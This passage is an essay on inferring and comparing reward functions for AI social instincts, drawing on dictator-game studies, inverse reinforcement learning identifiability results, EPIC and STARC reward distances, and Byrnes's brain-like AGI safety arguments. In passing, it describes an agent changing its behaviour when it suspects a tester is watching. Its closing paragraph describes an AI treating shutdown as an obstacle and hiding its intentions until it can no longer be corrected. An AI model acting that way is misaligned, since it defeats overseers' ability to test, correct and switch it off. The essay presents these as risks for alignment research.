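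Dana and colleagues considered three other explanations for leaving. Dictators might want to escape responsibility, might prefer a situation without a choice, or might think the experimenter wanted them to take the offer. All three should also have applied to the private game, where only one person left. But the samples were small. With 9 out of 21 leaving, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to nearly two thirds. The average gift was lower in the private game ($1.79, against $2.67), but that difference could be due to chance.

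The average can also be misleading. The mean gift in the first study was $2.40, but 30% of dictators offered half and 33% offered nothing. A simulated agent that always gave $2 or $3 would match the human average closely but resemble few of the people. Even those who gave nothing may have had different reasons, since some told the experimenters that they thought they were expected to keep all the money.

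Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, asked whether people give because they care about others or because they care what others think of them. They compared an ordinary game in which not even the experimenters knew who gave what with a version in which the receivers did not know they were in an experiment. People gave about the same in both, which suggests that those who still give under such strict anonymity do not do it for the receiver's good opinion.

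### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid an awkward choice by not finding out what it involves. In a 2007 experiment, Dana, Weber and Kuang offered dictators $6 for one option and $5 for another. In the plain version, everyone could see that the receiver would get $1 from the first option and $5 from the second, and about three quarters of dictators chose $5 each. In another version, the receiver's payments were equally likely to be the other way round, and the dictator had to click a button to find out. *First Show Me the Money* explains that dictators in this design see their own payment before they decide whether to look at the receiver's. Looking was free, but 44% of dictators didn't. When the $6 option did leave the receiver with $1, the share of dictators choosing the fair option was about half that in the plain version.

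A model in which people dislike being ahead cannot explain this. With b = 0.6, a dictator who looks can choose $5 each in one case (worth 5) and $6 with $5 for the receiver in the other (worth 5.4), for an average of 5.2. A dictator who takes the $6 without looking averages 4.2, so someone with this motive should look every time.

Other researchers repeated the experiment under double-blind conditions, with extra controls, and got the same result. A 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues covered 6,531 participants. About 40% of them avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. The evidence for this effect is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a difference between the ordinary and private games, which comes from the 45 dictators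 in the second study by Dana, Cain and Dawes. But similar cover made no difference to how people behaved in games where they were repaying trust or responding to an unfriendly act.

In a 1973 study, the psychologist Samuel Gaertner had seen something similar outside the laboratory. A Black caller rang white liberals and conservatives, said he had dialled the wrong number with his last coin, and asked them to call a tow truck. Liberals who heard the request helped more often than conservatives who heard it, but liberals were also more likely to hang up before he could make it. Counting only the people who heard the request would make the liberals look more concerned about the caller than they may have been.

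### What this says about Sympathy and Approval Reward

These experimenters were not testing Byrnes's proposal, so the comparison is our own inference. Sympathy Reward resembles concern for the receiver, and Approval Reward resembles concern about the receiver's opinion. A specification with only Approval Reward towards people who are present would have trouble explaining behaviour in the private game, and one with only a reward for the receiver's gain would have trouble explaining why some dictators paid to leave.

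The match is not exact, because Byrnes's circuit responds to how other people seem to feel, not to how much money they have. A receiver who never hears about the game feels no disappointment, so an agent with Sympathy Reward might also leave the game to spare the receiver's feelings. Byrnes would classify disappointment with the dictator under Approval Reward, because the receiver is then thinking about the dictator. In his specification, though, one circuit produces both rewards, so the experiments are evidence about the mixture of situations that trigger the circuit rather than the relative strength of two drives.

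Gifts in the private game do not prove sympathy either. A dictator can feel pride by imagining what a friend would think of the gift. In the experiments by Dana and colleagues, the experimenter could also see what each person gave. Koch and Normann prevented the experimenter from seeing the gifts, but their dictators could still imagine a friend's reaction.

The data do count against some versions of the circuit. In an online discussion of his proposal, Byrnes suggested that the friend/enemy parameter would be about 0 for a stranger until one finds a way to judge them. If it were exactly 0 for the anonymous receiver, the circuit would produce no reward for the receiver's pleasure or good opinion, and it would give the dictator no reason to give or to pay to leave. Someone could defend this version without changing the reward function by changing the assumptions about learning, so that people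 learn habits of giving among friends and carry them over to strangers.

### Rewards and planning cannot be separated by behaviour

Such defences are hard to rule out. Suppose that Ana does not visit a sick friend. The trouble of visiting him counts as −2 for her today. Perhaps his relief next week would be worth 3 to her, but she gives everything in the future half its proper weight, so it counts as 1.5 today. Or perhaps she weighs the future properly and his relief would be worth only 1.5. Both accounts predict that she stays at home.

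In this case, asking her now to promise a visit next month can help tell the two Anas apart, since both the cost and the relief are then in the future. The badly planning Ana agrees, because half of 3 is still more than half of 2, but the less caring Ana refuses. The difference would matter a great deal to a designer, because an AI that combined the first Ana's rewards with good planning would visit, and one with the second Ana's rewards would not.

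But this works only if those are the only two accounts. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers the case where any way of planning is possible. It defines a planner as a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so the planner includes all of a person's rationality, mistakes and biases. The observer sees only the policy. Theorem 1 states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This is true because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy.

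Observing an agent in more worlds usually reduces the ambiguities in the earlier theorems, but it need not reduce this one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even complete knowledge of a person's policy leaves the reward function entirely undetermined. They also use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever an AI does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

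One would normally answer that the strange explanations are too complicated to take seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that some of the strangest explanations are among the simplest. They describe three of them:

- A planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of 0 for everything.
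- A planner that always takes the action with the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- A planner that always takes the action with the smallest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, and a very short program can build each of these three from the policy. So each is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation that fits (Proposition 7). Suppose that a description of Ana's policy takes 1,000 bits, that turning it into one of these explanations takes 50 more, and that a sensible account of her feelings and biases takes 1,500. The standard way of preferring simple explanations halves the probability for each extra bit, so it would favour the strange explanation over the sensible one by a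 factor of 2⁴⁵⁰.

By Proposition 8, if a planner and a reward function fit someone's behaviour, then so do the reversed planner and the reversed reward function, and the second pair is about as simple as the first. Ana may be competent and want her friends to be happy, or she may want them to suffer and be so consistently bad at getting what she wants that she keeps helping them. If a designer believed the second account and installed its reward function in a competent AI, that AI would be cruel.

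The argument has some weak points. "About as simple" means within a constant number of bits, and a difference of only ten bits changes the prior probability by a factor of about 1,000, which could favour the sensible Ana over the reversed one. Program length also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their result fails in some artificial languages, and there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

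They also have not proved their Conjecture 9, that the sensible account is more complicated than the strange ones. They argue that a sensible account must record exactly how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It must also settle questions on which people disagree. In one well-known puzzle about risk, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Thousands of years of work on rationality have not produced a simple method for inferring motives from behaviour.

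People still judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour, such as which desires are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few would be enough.

The tester writes the simulated agents' learning algorithm and so knows how they plan, but nobody knows how people plan. When an agent behaves unlike people, the reward function, the learning algorithm, or both may be wrong. When it behaves like people, both may still be wrong, because their errors can cancel out. Comparing agents with human data therefore always tests a specification together with assumptions about how people learn and plan.

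### A model trained directly on human choices

Someone who only wanted to predict people's behaviour could skip the reward function. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* on Centaur, an existing language model that they had trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did, and it could also predict choices under new cover stories and in new kinds of task.

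Wei Liu and Nai Ding then tested whether Centaur was following the task instructions by removing or changing them, in one case ordering the model to give a fixed answer. Centaur often still predicted the answers people had given under the original instructions, so it was probably relying on other patterns in the data. But Centaur had trained on intact instructions, which did little to teach it how to handle misleading ones, and the finding does not change its accuracy on normal tasks.

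Even a perfect Centaur would supply only the human policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already has. It could show how predictable people are in a given experiment, and so how much of their predictable behaviour a candidate specification fails to explain. But it contains no separate part that a designer could identify as a social instinct, edit, and install in another agent.

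### Byrnes's two safety arguments

If an AI were within the human range in every respect, nobody would need to know which specification was correct. Byrnes expects AI to fall outside that range, so he wants a more rigorous argument for its safety, based on a theory of how instincts and experience combine.

An AI's upbringing, for example, will probably be very different from a child's. Byrnes estimates that an AI that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person could go through the equivalent of 20 years of experience in a week. Training it with 5,000 hours of normal-speed conversation with people would take 30 weeks, so a competitor who left the conversations out would finish far earlier. Byrnes speculates that an AI could instead learn mostly from sped-up videos, with labels that tell it which characters to admire. No child has grown up like that, so there are no human data about the result.

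Improving the instincts would also take the AI outside the range. For example, Byrnes would like to weaken the circuits behind jealousy, but thinks people's sense of fairness may develop from the same reactions. If so, an AI without jealousy might not care about fairness. Studies of ordinary people could not show this directly, because ordinary people have both.

Behaviour within the human range is not very reassuring either. Byrnes thinks that some sociopaths have unusually low arousal, which scales down every reward from the compassion/spite circuit while leaving drives such as hunger at normal strength. A simulated agent with low arousal could therefore match real people quite accurately and still be dangerous. Ideas of a good life also differ between societies. Byrnes points to changing attitudes to slavery and genocide, which presumably came from much the same instincts combined with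 different experience.

Human data can help build the theory Byrnes wants by refuting proposed accounts, although a defender can sometimes rescue a specification by changing the assumptions about learning. Some people paid to leave the dictator game, which refutes any account in which only the final amounts of money matter. The data on siblings also count against a rule based only on living together. If a candidate has passed such tests so far, so has every other candidate that makes the same predictions, including those nobody has written down.

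## Evidence that can separate rival specifications

Most tests so far used one kind of world for each agent. Testers can also observe the same agent in several worlds, run experiments for which the candidate specifications predict different results, and look inside brains or the agents they train. This evidence can remove ambiguity that longer testing cannot, but each kind depends on conditions that are easier to meet in a simulation than in human society.

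### Choosing the worlds

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why behaviour fails to reveal a reward function. The first, representational unidentifiability, is that some reward functions differ only in scale. An agent that gets 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four situations makes the same choices in every world as an agent that gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so nobody needs to know which numbers are right. The second, experimental unidentifiability, is that the observed world may be too limited to separate two rewards that would lead to different choices elsewhere. More experiments can remove this ambiguity.

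They prove this for an experimenter who can set the transition dynamics at will. The agent always makes a best choice, its reward depends only on the situation it is in, and the experimenter sees its whole policy. The procedure works like this:

1. Pair up the situations and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other one in the pair. Keep the situation it prefers from each pair, and repeat until only the best is left. Find the worst in the same way.
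2. In every remaining situation, let the agent either stay or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst situation with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.
3. Raise α if the agent gambles and lower it if the agent stays, halving the possible range each time. On a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the situation is worth 1 − α at the point where the agent is indifferent.

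The experimenter can test all the pairs in a round, and later all the gambles in a round, in a single world. With 1,024 situations, finding the best takes 10 worlds, finding the worst takes another 10, and placing every other situation to within 1% of the range between them takes 7 more. If the situations include the content partner and the dependent partner, one choice between them distinguishes the reward for others' wellbeing, R1, from the reward for being needed, R2.

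A constant reward, such as zero, fits any behaviour, so the procedure guarantees the right answer only if the true reward is not constant.

Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also study an experimenter who must choose from a fixed set of worlds. After each observation, their algorithm picks the world guaranteed to shrink the set of reward functions that still fit the most, however the agent behaves. They tested it on simulated agents in a maze of 10 by 10 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the experimenter could only add walls. With a single maze, the estimate for at least one square was off by more than 5, even with the best maze and settings they tried. After 25 mazes chosen by the algorithm, the largest error was about 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. The algorithm needed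 only 16 mazes to match the random method's result.

This algorithm starts with every reward function within certain limits, so it does not need a list of rival specifications. It does need a complete list of the situations to which a reward could apply, which for a social agent would have to include thoughts.

### When two worlds are enough

Softmax agents reveal more about their rewards, and Cao and colleagues showed when two observations of such an agent are enough. A world with n situations and k actions in each has n × k rewards to find. The probabilities of the actions in a situation must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. The n missing numbers are the agent's values for the situations. For example, an observer who sees Ana help Ben cannot tell how much she likes helping and how much she likes what follows.

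A second world with the same reward but different dynamics or a different discount adds equations, giving n × k equations for 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues call the pair of worlds value-distinguishing if these equations determine the values up to a constant, and prove that the reward is then also known up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of potentials. If one potential in the first world and another in the second turn the true reward into the same new reward, that new reward also fits both worlds, and the observer can't tell it from the true one.

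The helping example shows how this works. Let X be the reward for a content partner minus the reward for ignoring the partner, and Y the same difference for a dependent partner. In the simulation, where help leaves the partner content 90% of the time, an R1-agent's choices show that helping is worth 0.3 more than ignoring. If the tester also observes it in a world where the odds are 50-50, helping is worth 0.1 less. The equations are

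0.9X + 0.1Y = 0.3
0.5X + 0.5Y = −0.1

The only solution is X = 0.4 and Y = −0.6, which fits R1. Under R2, X would be −0.6 and Y would be 8.4. Adding a constant to all three rewards would not change the answer, so that constant remains unknown.

The odds in the two worlds must differ by enough to outweigh the errors in the data. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that X − Y is the change in the worth of helping divided by the change in the odds. If the odds are 90% in the first world and 89% in the second, an error of 0.01 in the measured worth of helping shifts X − Y by 1, which is as large as the true difference. If the second world's odds are 50%, the same error shifts X − Y by only 0.025. Measuring the worth of helping even to a standard error of 0.01 takes about 11,000 choices from an agent with β = 2.

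In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned the condition into a check that a computer can run on the dynamics before anyone observes the agent. For two worlds with n situations, they arrange the dynamics and discounts in a matrix with 2n columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of its columns are independent. The check extends to three or more worlds. All 100 of their randomly generated pairs of worlds, with 18 situations and five actions, passed it.

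### What several worlds leave open

Random worlds pass easily, but worlds with a regular structure may not. In the example, changing only the discount does not separate R1 from R2. If the agent gets its reward one step later, on finding the partner content or dependent, helping brings 0.9γ under both R1 and R2 for any γ. Rolland and colleagues show that policies under two discounts in one world identify the reward only under the condition that lets a single policy reveal a state-only reward. The potential that converts R1 into R2 violates that condition.

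They also prove that the reward stays unidentified, however many worlds one observes, if some feature of the world develops independently of the agent and of everything else. Weather is a typical example, but strangers in a distant town would also count if the agent cannot affect them. One candidate could reward the agent for the strangers' happiness and another could ignore it, and both would lead to the same choices in every such world. The difference would show in the agent's behavior only after it had gained influence over the town.

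The result also assumes that the reward for an action in a situation is the same in both worlds. This matters especially for compassion, because if the reward depends on how the partner feels afterwards, its average changes with the odds. The tester has to treat the partner's feelings as part of the next situation, as the example does, and so needs some measure of those feelings.

A tester who built the agents already knows their rewards, so these results would be useful mainly for inferring the rewards of people. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one person whose surroundings change over time, instead of different people in different places. A natural example would be someone who moves from a village to a city, where strangers rarely see what a person does. But that person brings habits from the village, and the theorems describe agents that have already adapted to their new environment.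 The theorems also assume that the observer knows how the agent plans, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed one cannot learn from behaviour alone.

### Experiments on which the candidates disagree

Testers with a list of candidate specifications can look for the experiment that best separates the candidates. Psychologists call one systematic way of doing this adaptive design optimization. The tester gives each candidate a probability, works out how informative each possible experiment would be, runs the most informative one, updates the probabilities, and uses them to choose the next experiment.

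Suppose the tester wants to know which of four token-givers describes a certain person. S rewards the partner's benefit, A rewards being seen, P adds imagined approval, and M mixes concern for the partner with approval. All four are equally likely at first. The table shows how often each would give the token in four possible experiments.

| Experiment | S | A | P | M | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
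| Someone sees the gift | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 0 bits |
| Nobody sees the gift | 88.1% | 11.9% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 0.24 bits |
| Nobody sees the gift, keeping pays 1.5 | 73.1% | 4.7% | 35.4% | 35.4% | 0.20 bits |
| Someone sees the gift, but it is useless to the partner | 11.9% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 40.1% | 0.35 bits |

The last column shows how much a single choice should reduce the tester's uncertainty about which candidate is right. That uncertainty starts at 2 bits because the four candidates are equally likely. The reduction equals the uncertainty about whether the person will give, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the tester knew the right candidate. In the first experiment, all four candidates make the same prediction, so the choice gives no information about which is right.

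The tester therefore starts with the useless token. If the person gives it away, multiplying each candidate's probability by its prediction and rescaling gives 38.6% each for A and P, 17.6% for M and 5.2% for S. With these probabilities, the private gift becomes the most informative experiment, at 0.21 bits, because it separates A from P. Offering the useless token again would yield 0.20 bits.

The method saves a lot of data, but it can choose only among experiments and candidates that someone has written down.

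The probabilities always add up to 1, so some candidate has to come out ahead even if all of them are wrong. Suppose the person seeks the imagined approval of a fictional hero who cares about the same things as the friends P refers to. This explanation would make the same predictions as P in all four experiments, and the tester would end up nearly certain of P. Yet the person might behave quite differently after reading a book with another hero. The experiments that best separate the listed candidates may not expose an unlisted one, so it makes sense to reserve some trials for randomly chosen situations and check whether the leading candidate predicts them well.

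### Looking for the circuit in the brain

Cao and colleagues note that an observer can identify an agent's rewards only up to a constant unless the observer can see the agent's rewards or values directly. Brain research might make something like this direct observation possible. If the signals that carry reward were known, researchers could record whether one fires when a friend benefits and nobody is watching, which is where S and A differ.

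In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes guesses that the "thinking of a conspecific" signal comes from one of the small cell groups in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, because many of them take part in social behaviour. To find it, he would first locate a brainstem detector, such as the one for faces, then trace where its output goes and study each destination in turn. He expects most of the short-term predictors to be clusters of neurons in the amygdala, the lateral septum or part of the nucleus accumbens. He says that these are guesses and that he does not know exactly how the training signal reaches the predictors.

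Mice provide the clearest evidence that such cell groups exist. In 2014, Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues at Harvard studied neurons in the medial preoptic area that produce the signalling molecule galanin. Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups, but when the researchers activated these neurons with light, the males became less aggressive and groomed the pups. Destroying the neurons severely impaired parental care in both sexes.

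In 2025, Ding Liu, Dulac and colleagues described two other groups of neurons in the same region. One is active while a mouse is alone, and the other when it rejoins its companions. Isolated mice seek more contact when reunited, much as hungry animals eat more, and the researchers link the first group to the need for company and the second to its satisfaction. They also found the need depends on touch, since mice that could see, hear and smell their neighbours through a divider still behaved as if they had been alone.

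These results favour specifications that give parenting and the need for company their own innate circuits over ones in which both come entirely from general learning. Byrnes cites the rodent evidence for the same purpose in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which summarises his revisions to an earlier series. He expects people to have similar cell groups. He also argues that an AI program like MuZero, if its reward were always 0, would act randomly forever and would not "start fighting for justice".

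The work on isolation also suggests a gap in the compassion/spite circuit as described by the formula r = c × a × f × p, which has no term for how long someone has been alone. A need that builds up during isolation would be either a rival explanation for why people seek company or another instinct alongside the circuit. A simulation could test this by separating agents for different lengths of time and measuring how much contact they seek afterwards.

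The mouse studies are much less informative about the rule inside a circuit. Light can switch parental care on, but this does not show whether the natural trigger is a pup's smell, its cry or some sign that it is better off. The cells might also direct the behaviour without supplying any reward for it. And a pup does not admire its parents as Approval Reward requires, so parenting in mice is a poor test of S against A. Researchers cannot destroy cells in a person's hypothalamus, and cell groups this small are hard to distinguish in brain scans.

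Where to look for evidence also depends on whether the cortex learns from scratch, as Byrnes claims. He acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists, including Cosmides, Tooby and Steven Pinker, would probably disagree. If they are right that the cortex contains innate social modules, a complete map of the hypothalamus would still leave out part of the specification.

### Reading what a simulated agent has learned

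Testers can examine simulated agents far more thoroughly than brains, because they can copy an agent, pause it and read every number in it. Agents with the feeding reward and the smile reward had identical learned values, so reading the values does not always reveal the instinct behind them. But the tester already has the instinct's code, and might use the learned values to predict how the agent will behave in situations the test left out, for example by checking whether it values a partner's benefit or an onlooker's attention. An agent that suspects a hidden tester is watching can adjust its actions, but it would find it harder to hide values that the tester reads directly.

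Byrnes supports research of this kind, known as interpretability, and wants it to be part of a larger plan. He warns against relying on it to make brain-like AI safe, for four reasons:

- Some of what an agent learns may be impossible to describe. Byrnes's example is the thousands of small habits that a charismatic salesperson uses.
- If it takes careful work to understand one entry in the agent's store of knowledge, there may be millions more.
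- The agent goes on learning, so its knowledge and desires change after the inspection.
- A company that keeps pausing its AI to inspect it could lose to a less careful competitor.

Byrnes thinks the four problems would remain even if a brain-like AI were easier to read than a language model, as some people suggest it might be.

The difficulties of inspecting an agent's learned values matter less for comparing specifications than for monitoring a deployed AI. A tester can pause a simulation for as long as necessary, and needs to understand only the few entries on which the candidates should differ. In the feeding example, these are the agent's weights for being fed and for smiling. Finding the equivalent entries in an agent with a rich understanding of people would be much harder. Even if the tester found them, the agent's behaviour might not follow its learned values, as the CoinRun agent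 shows.

The third problem is the most serious for this purpose. Byrnes says that designers choose only an AI's "childhood environment", and compares them to parents whose children move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better. He thinks that, as a first approximation, an AI's behaviour after a long time in the real world will depend on its innate reward function and the real world, but not on its childhood. If so, test results from the end of a simulated upbringing go out of date.

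### Whether one answer is necessary

Separating the remaining candidates may seem excessive if they would all produce good behavior. Skalse and colleagues point out that finding a unique reward function is often unnecessary.

To use this reply, a designer has to know how much the differences between the remaining candidates matter. Comparing their reward values directly doesn't show this, because doubling every reward changes all the values but none of the choices. Running agents in the test world doesn't show it either. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Both choose A when it is available, but without A the agent chooses C, the option the user likes least.

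They propose a distance between reward functions, which they call EPIC, that does not require training an agent. It first replaces each reward function with a standard version that is the same for all reward functions that differ only by potential shaping:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × m(s′) − m(s) − γ × m̄

Here m(s) is the average reward in situation s when the action and the next situation are random, and m̄ is the average of m over all situations. The second step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the standard versions of two reward functions over a chosen mixture of events, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for exactly opposite ones and 0.71 for uncorrelated ones.

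For S and A, we can take two situations, one with an onlooker and one without, and let the agent keep or give the token equally often. With γ = 0.9, the distance depends on the share of the coverage made up of situations without an onlooker.

| Share of the coverage without an onlooker | EPIC distance between S and A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.13 |
| 5% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.71 |

Unlike a behavioural test, EPIC can use events that never happen in the simulation, because it only needs the two programs. Including a single private gift in the coverage is enough to show that S and A differ, but a designer who does not think of private gifts will get a distance of 0.

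Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret, the reward one loses under one reward function by following the best policy for the other. The regret is at most

16 × K × (size of the reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

K is the largest factor by which the two policies produce an event more often than the coverage does, and it is never below 1. The limit holds for any dynamics, provided the coverage includes every event the policies produce. If private gifts occur in deployment but not in the coverage, no finite K exists and the guarantee no longer holds.

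The limit can also be too loose to help. With 1% private gifts in the coverage, the limit is about 34 for an agent that follows A when S is correct, even in the best case of K = 1. But the most anyone can lose under S is 10, by always keeping the token. The limit would fall below 10 only if the distance were less than about 0.04.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticise EPIC partly because its guarantee covers only optimal policies, and real agents are rarely optimal. They propose a family of distances that also ignore differences due to S′-redistribution, then rescale each reward to a standard size and measure the gap. For a given world, a STARC distance sets both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case regret. A small distance therefore means the rewards are nearly interchangeable there, and a large one means swapping them can lead to a bad result. Any other distance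 that sets both limits must agree with STARC up to constant factors. In their experiments, STARC tracked the worst-case regret more closely than earlier distances did.

The STARC distance between two rewards depends on the dynamics of the world, so it can change when the dynamics change. In the simulation, the distance between R1 and R2 is 0. If help leaves the partner content 94% of the time instead of 90%, and the agent has only this one decision to make, the two rewards are exact opposites and the distance takes its largest possible value. EPIC doesn't use the dynamics, so it gives R1 and R2 the same nonzero distance in both worlds. A designer who knows the deployment world can get a precise answer from STARC, but one who doesn't has to use EPIC's looser answer.

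Designers can compute the distance between two reward functions only if both are available as programs, so they can compare two candidates but cannot compare a candidate with the true human reward function. Gleave and colleagues suggest that when different methods or data sources produce similar rewards, the largest cluster is more likely to be right. That is reasonable if the methods make independent mistakes. But rival specifications could easily share an error if they all come from people who share Byrnes's picture of the brain and all passed the same simulations.

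### Choosing a candidate that is safe in any case

A designer may not need the true specification. Lazzati and Metelli's rule judges losses by each candidate's own reward, which led to the odd advice to make partners dependent. The designer could instead judge every candidate by what the people affected would want, and install the one whose worst behaviour is most acceptable. Among the token-givers, this would be S, even if people are more like P.

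Choosing S because it looks kinder gives up part of the reason for copying human instincts, which is that human life shows what they can produce. Nobody has observed a population of pure S-agents. S gives a reward of 2 each time the partner benefits and no penalty when the partner's situation gets worse, so an S-agent might do well by keeping its partner poor and helping repeatedly. Designers who choose S have to find such flaws without a human example.

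### Keeping the agent where the candidates agree

Designers could also deploy the agent only in situations where all the remaining candidates lead to good behaviour. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for this when a tester has observed softmax agents with the same reward in two worlds. Every reward that fits both sets of observations will produce the right policy in a third world if and only if watching an agent there would reveal nothing further about the reward. A computer can check this by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

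In the helping example, observations at 90% and at 50% determine the worth of helping at any other odds, including 100%. Observations at 90% alone do not determine it even at 94%. Rolland and colleagues also tested a grid world in which a wind outside the agent's control pushes it around. The reward was never fully identifiable, as their theorem predicts, but data from agents in four wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for other patterns. In a model of a firm's investments, observing the firm under two levels of economic uncertainty was enough to predict its choices at a level 15 times higher than the larger of the two. So the allowed conditions can extend well beyond those the tester observed.

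The condition assumes that the third world has the same situations and actions as the first two, so the check does not apply to an agent that learns a new action, such as staging a gift. The tester must also know the dynamics of the third world. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated dynamics can change the rank, and they give a margin by which the check must succeed if the estimates are inexact. Estimating how people will react to an AI is much harder than estimating the wind in a grid world.

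When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward in the same investment model was some combination of three known features, such as sales and the cost of investment, two worlds were enough to identify it exactly, with no unknown constant. A specification with a few adjustable settings, such as the weight of arousal or of imagined approval, limits the possibilities in a similar way. If the true instinct is among them, a modest number of worlds could be enough to find it, and any remaining ambiguity could be small enough to ignore.

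The reply fails, though, if the list is wrong. By Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and Abate, the claim that every surviving candidate behaves acceptably is false if the candidates include all reward functions. It can be true only for a shorter list that leaves out the bad ones, and behaviour in the training world cannot justify leaving them out because they fit that behaviour too. Evidence from the brain might justify it, for example by showing that the circuit takes input from a friend's apparent feelings and not from how many people depend on its owner. Such evidence may be the most useful result of the search for hypothalamic cells, even if the search never produces a complete specification.

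Changed dynamics cause trouble even with a good list, because designers can't stop the world from changing. Deploying the agent in a few approved settings would help only while it stays there. Byrnes also expects that at some point researchers will no longer be able to fix mistakes as they do today, by training an agent, watching what it does, turning it off if it misbehaves, changing the reward or the training, and trying again. An agent that plans well enough would treat being switched off as one more obstacle, and might hide its intentions until its designers could no longer correct it. Designers can therefore correct a poor choice among the surviving specifications after deployment only while the agent is not yet that capable.
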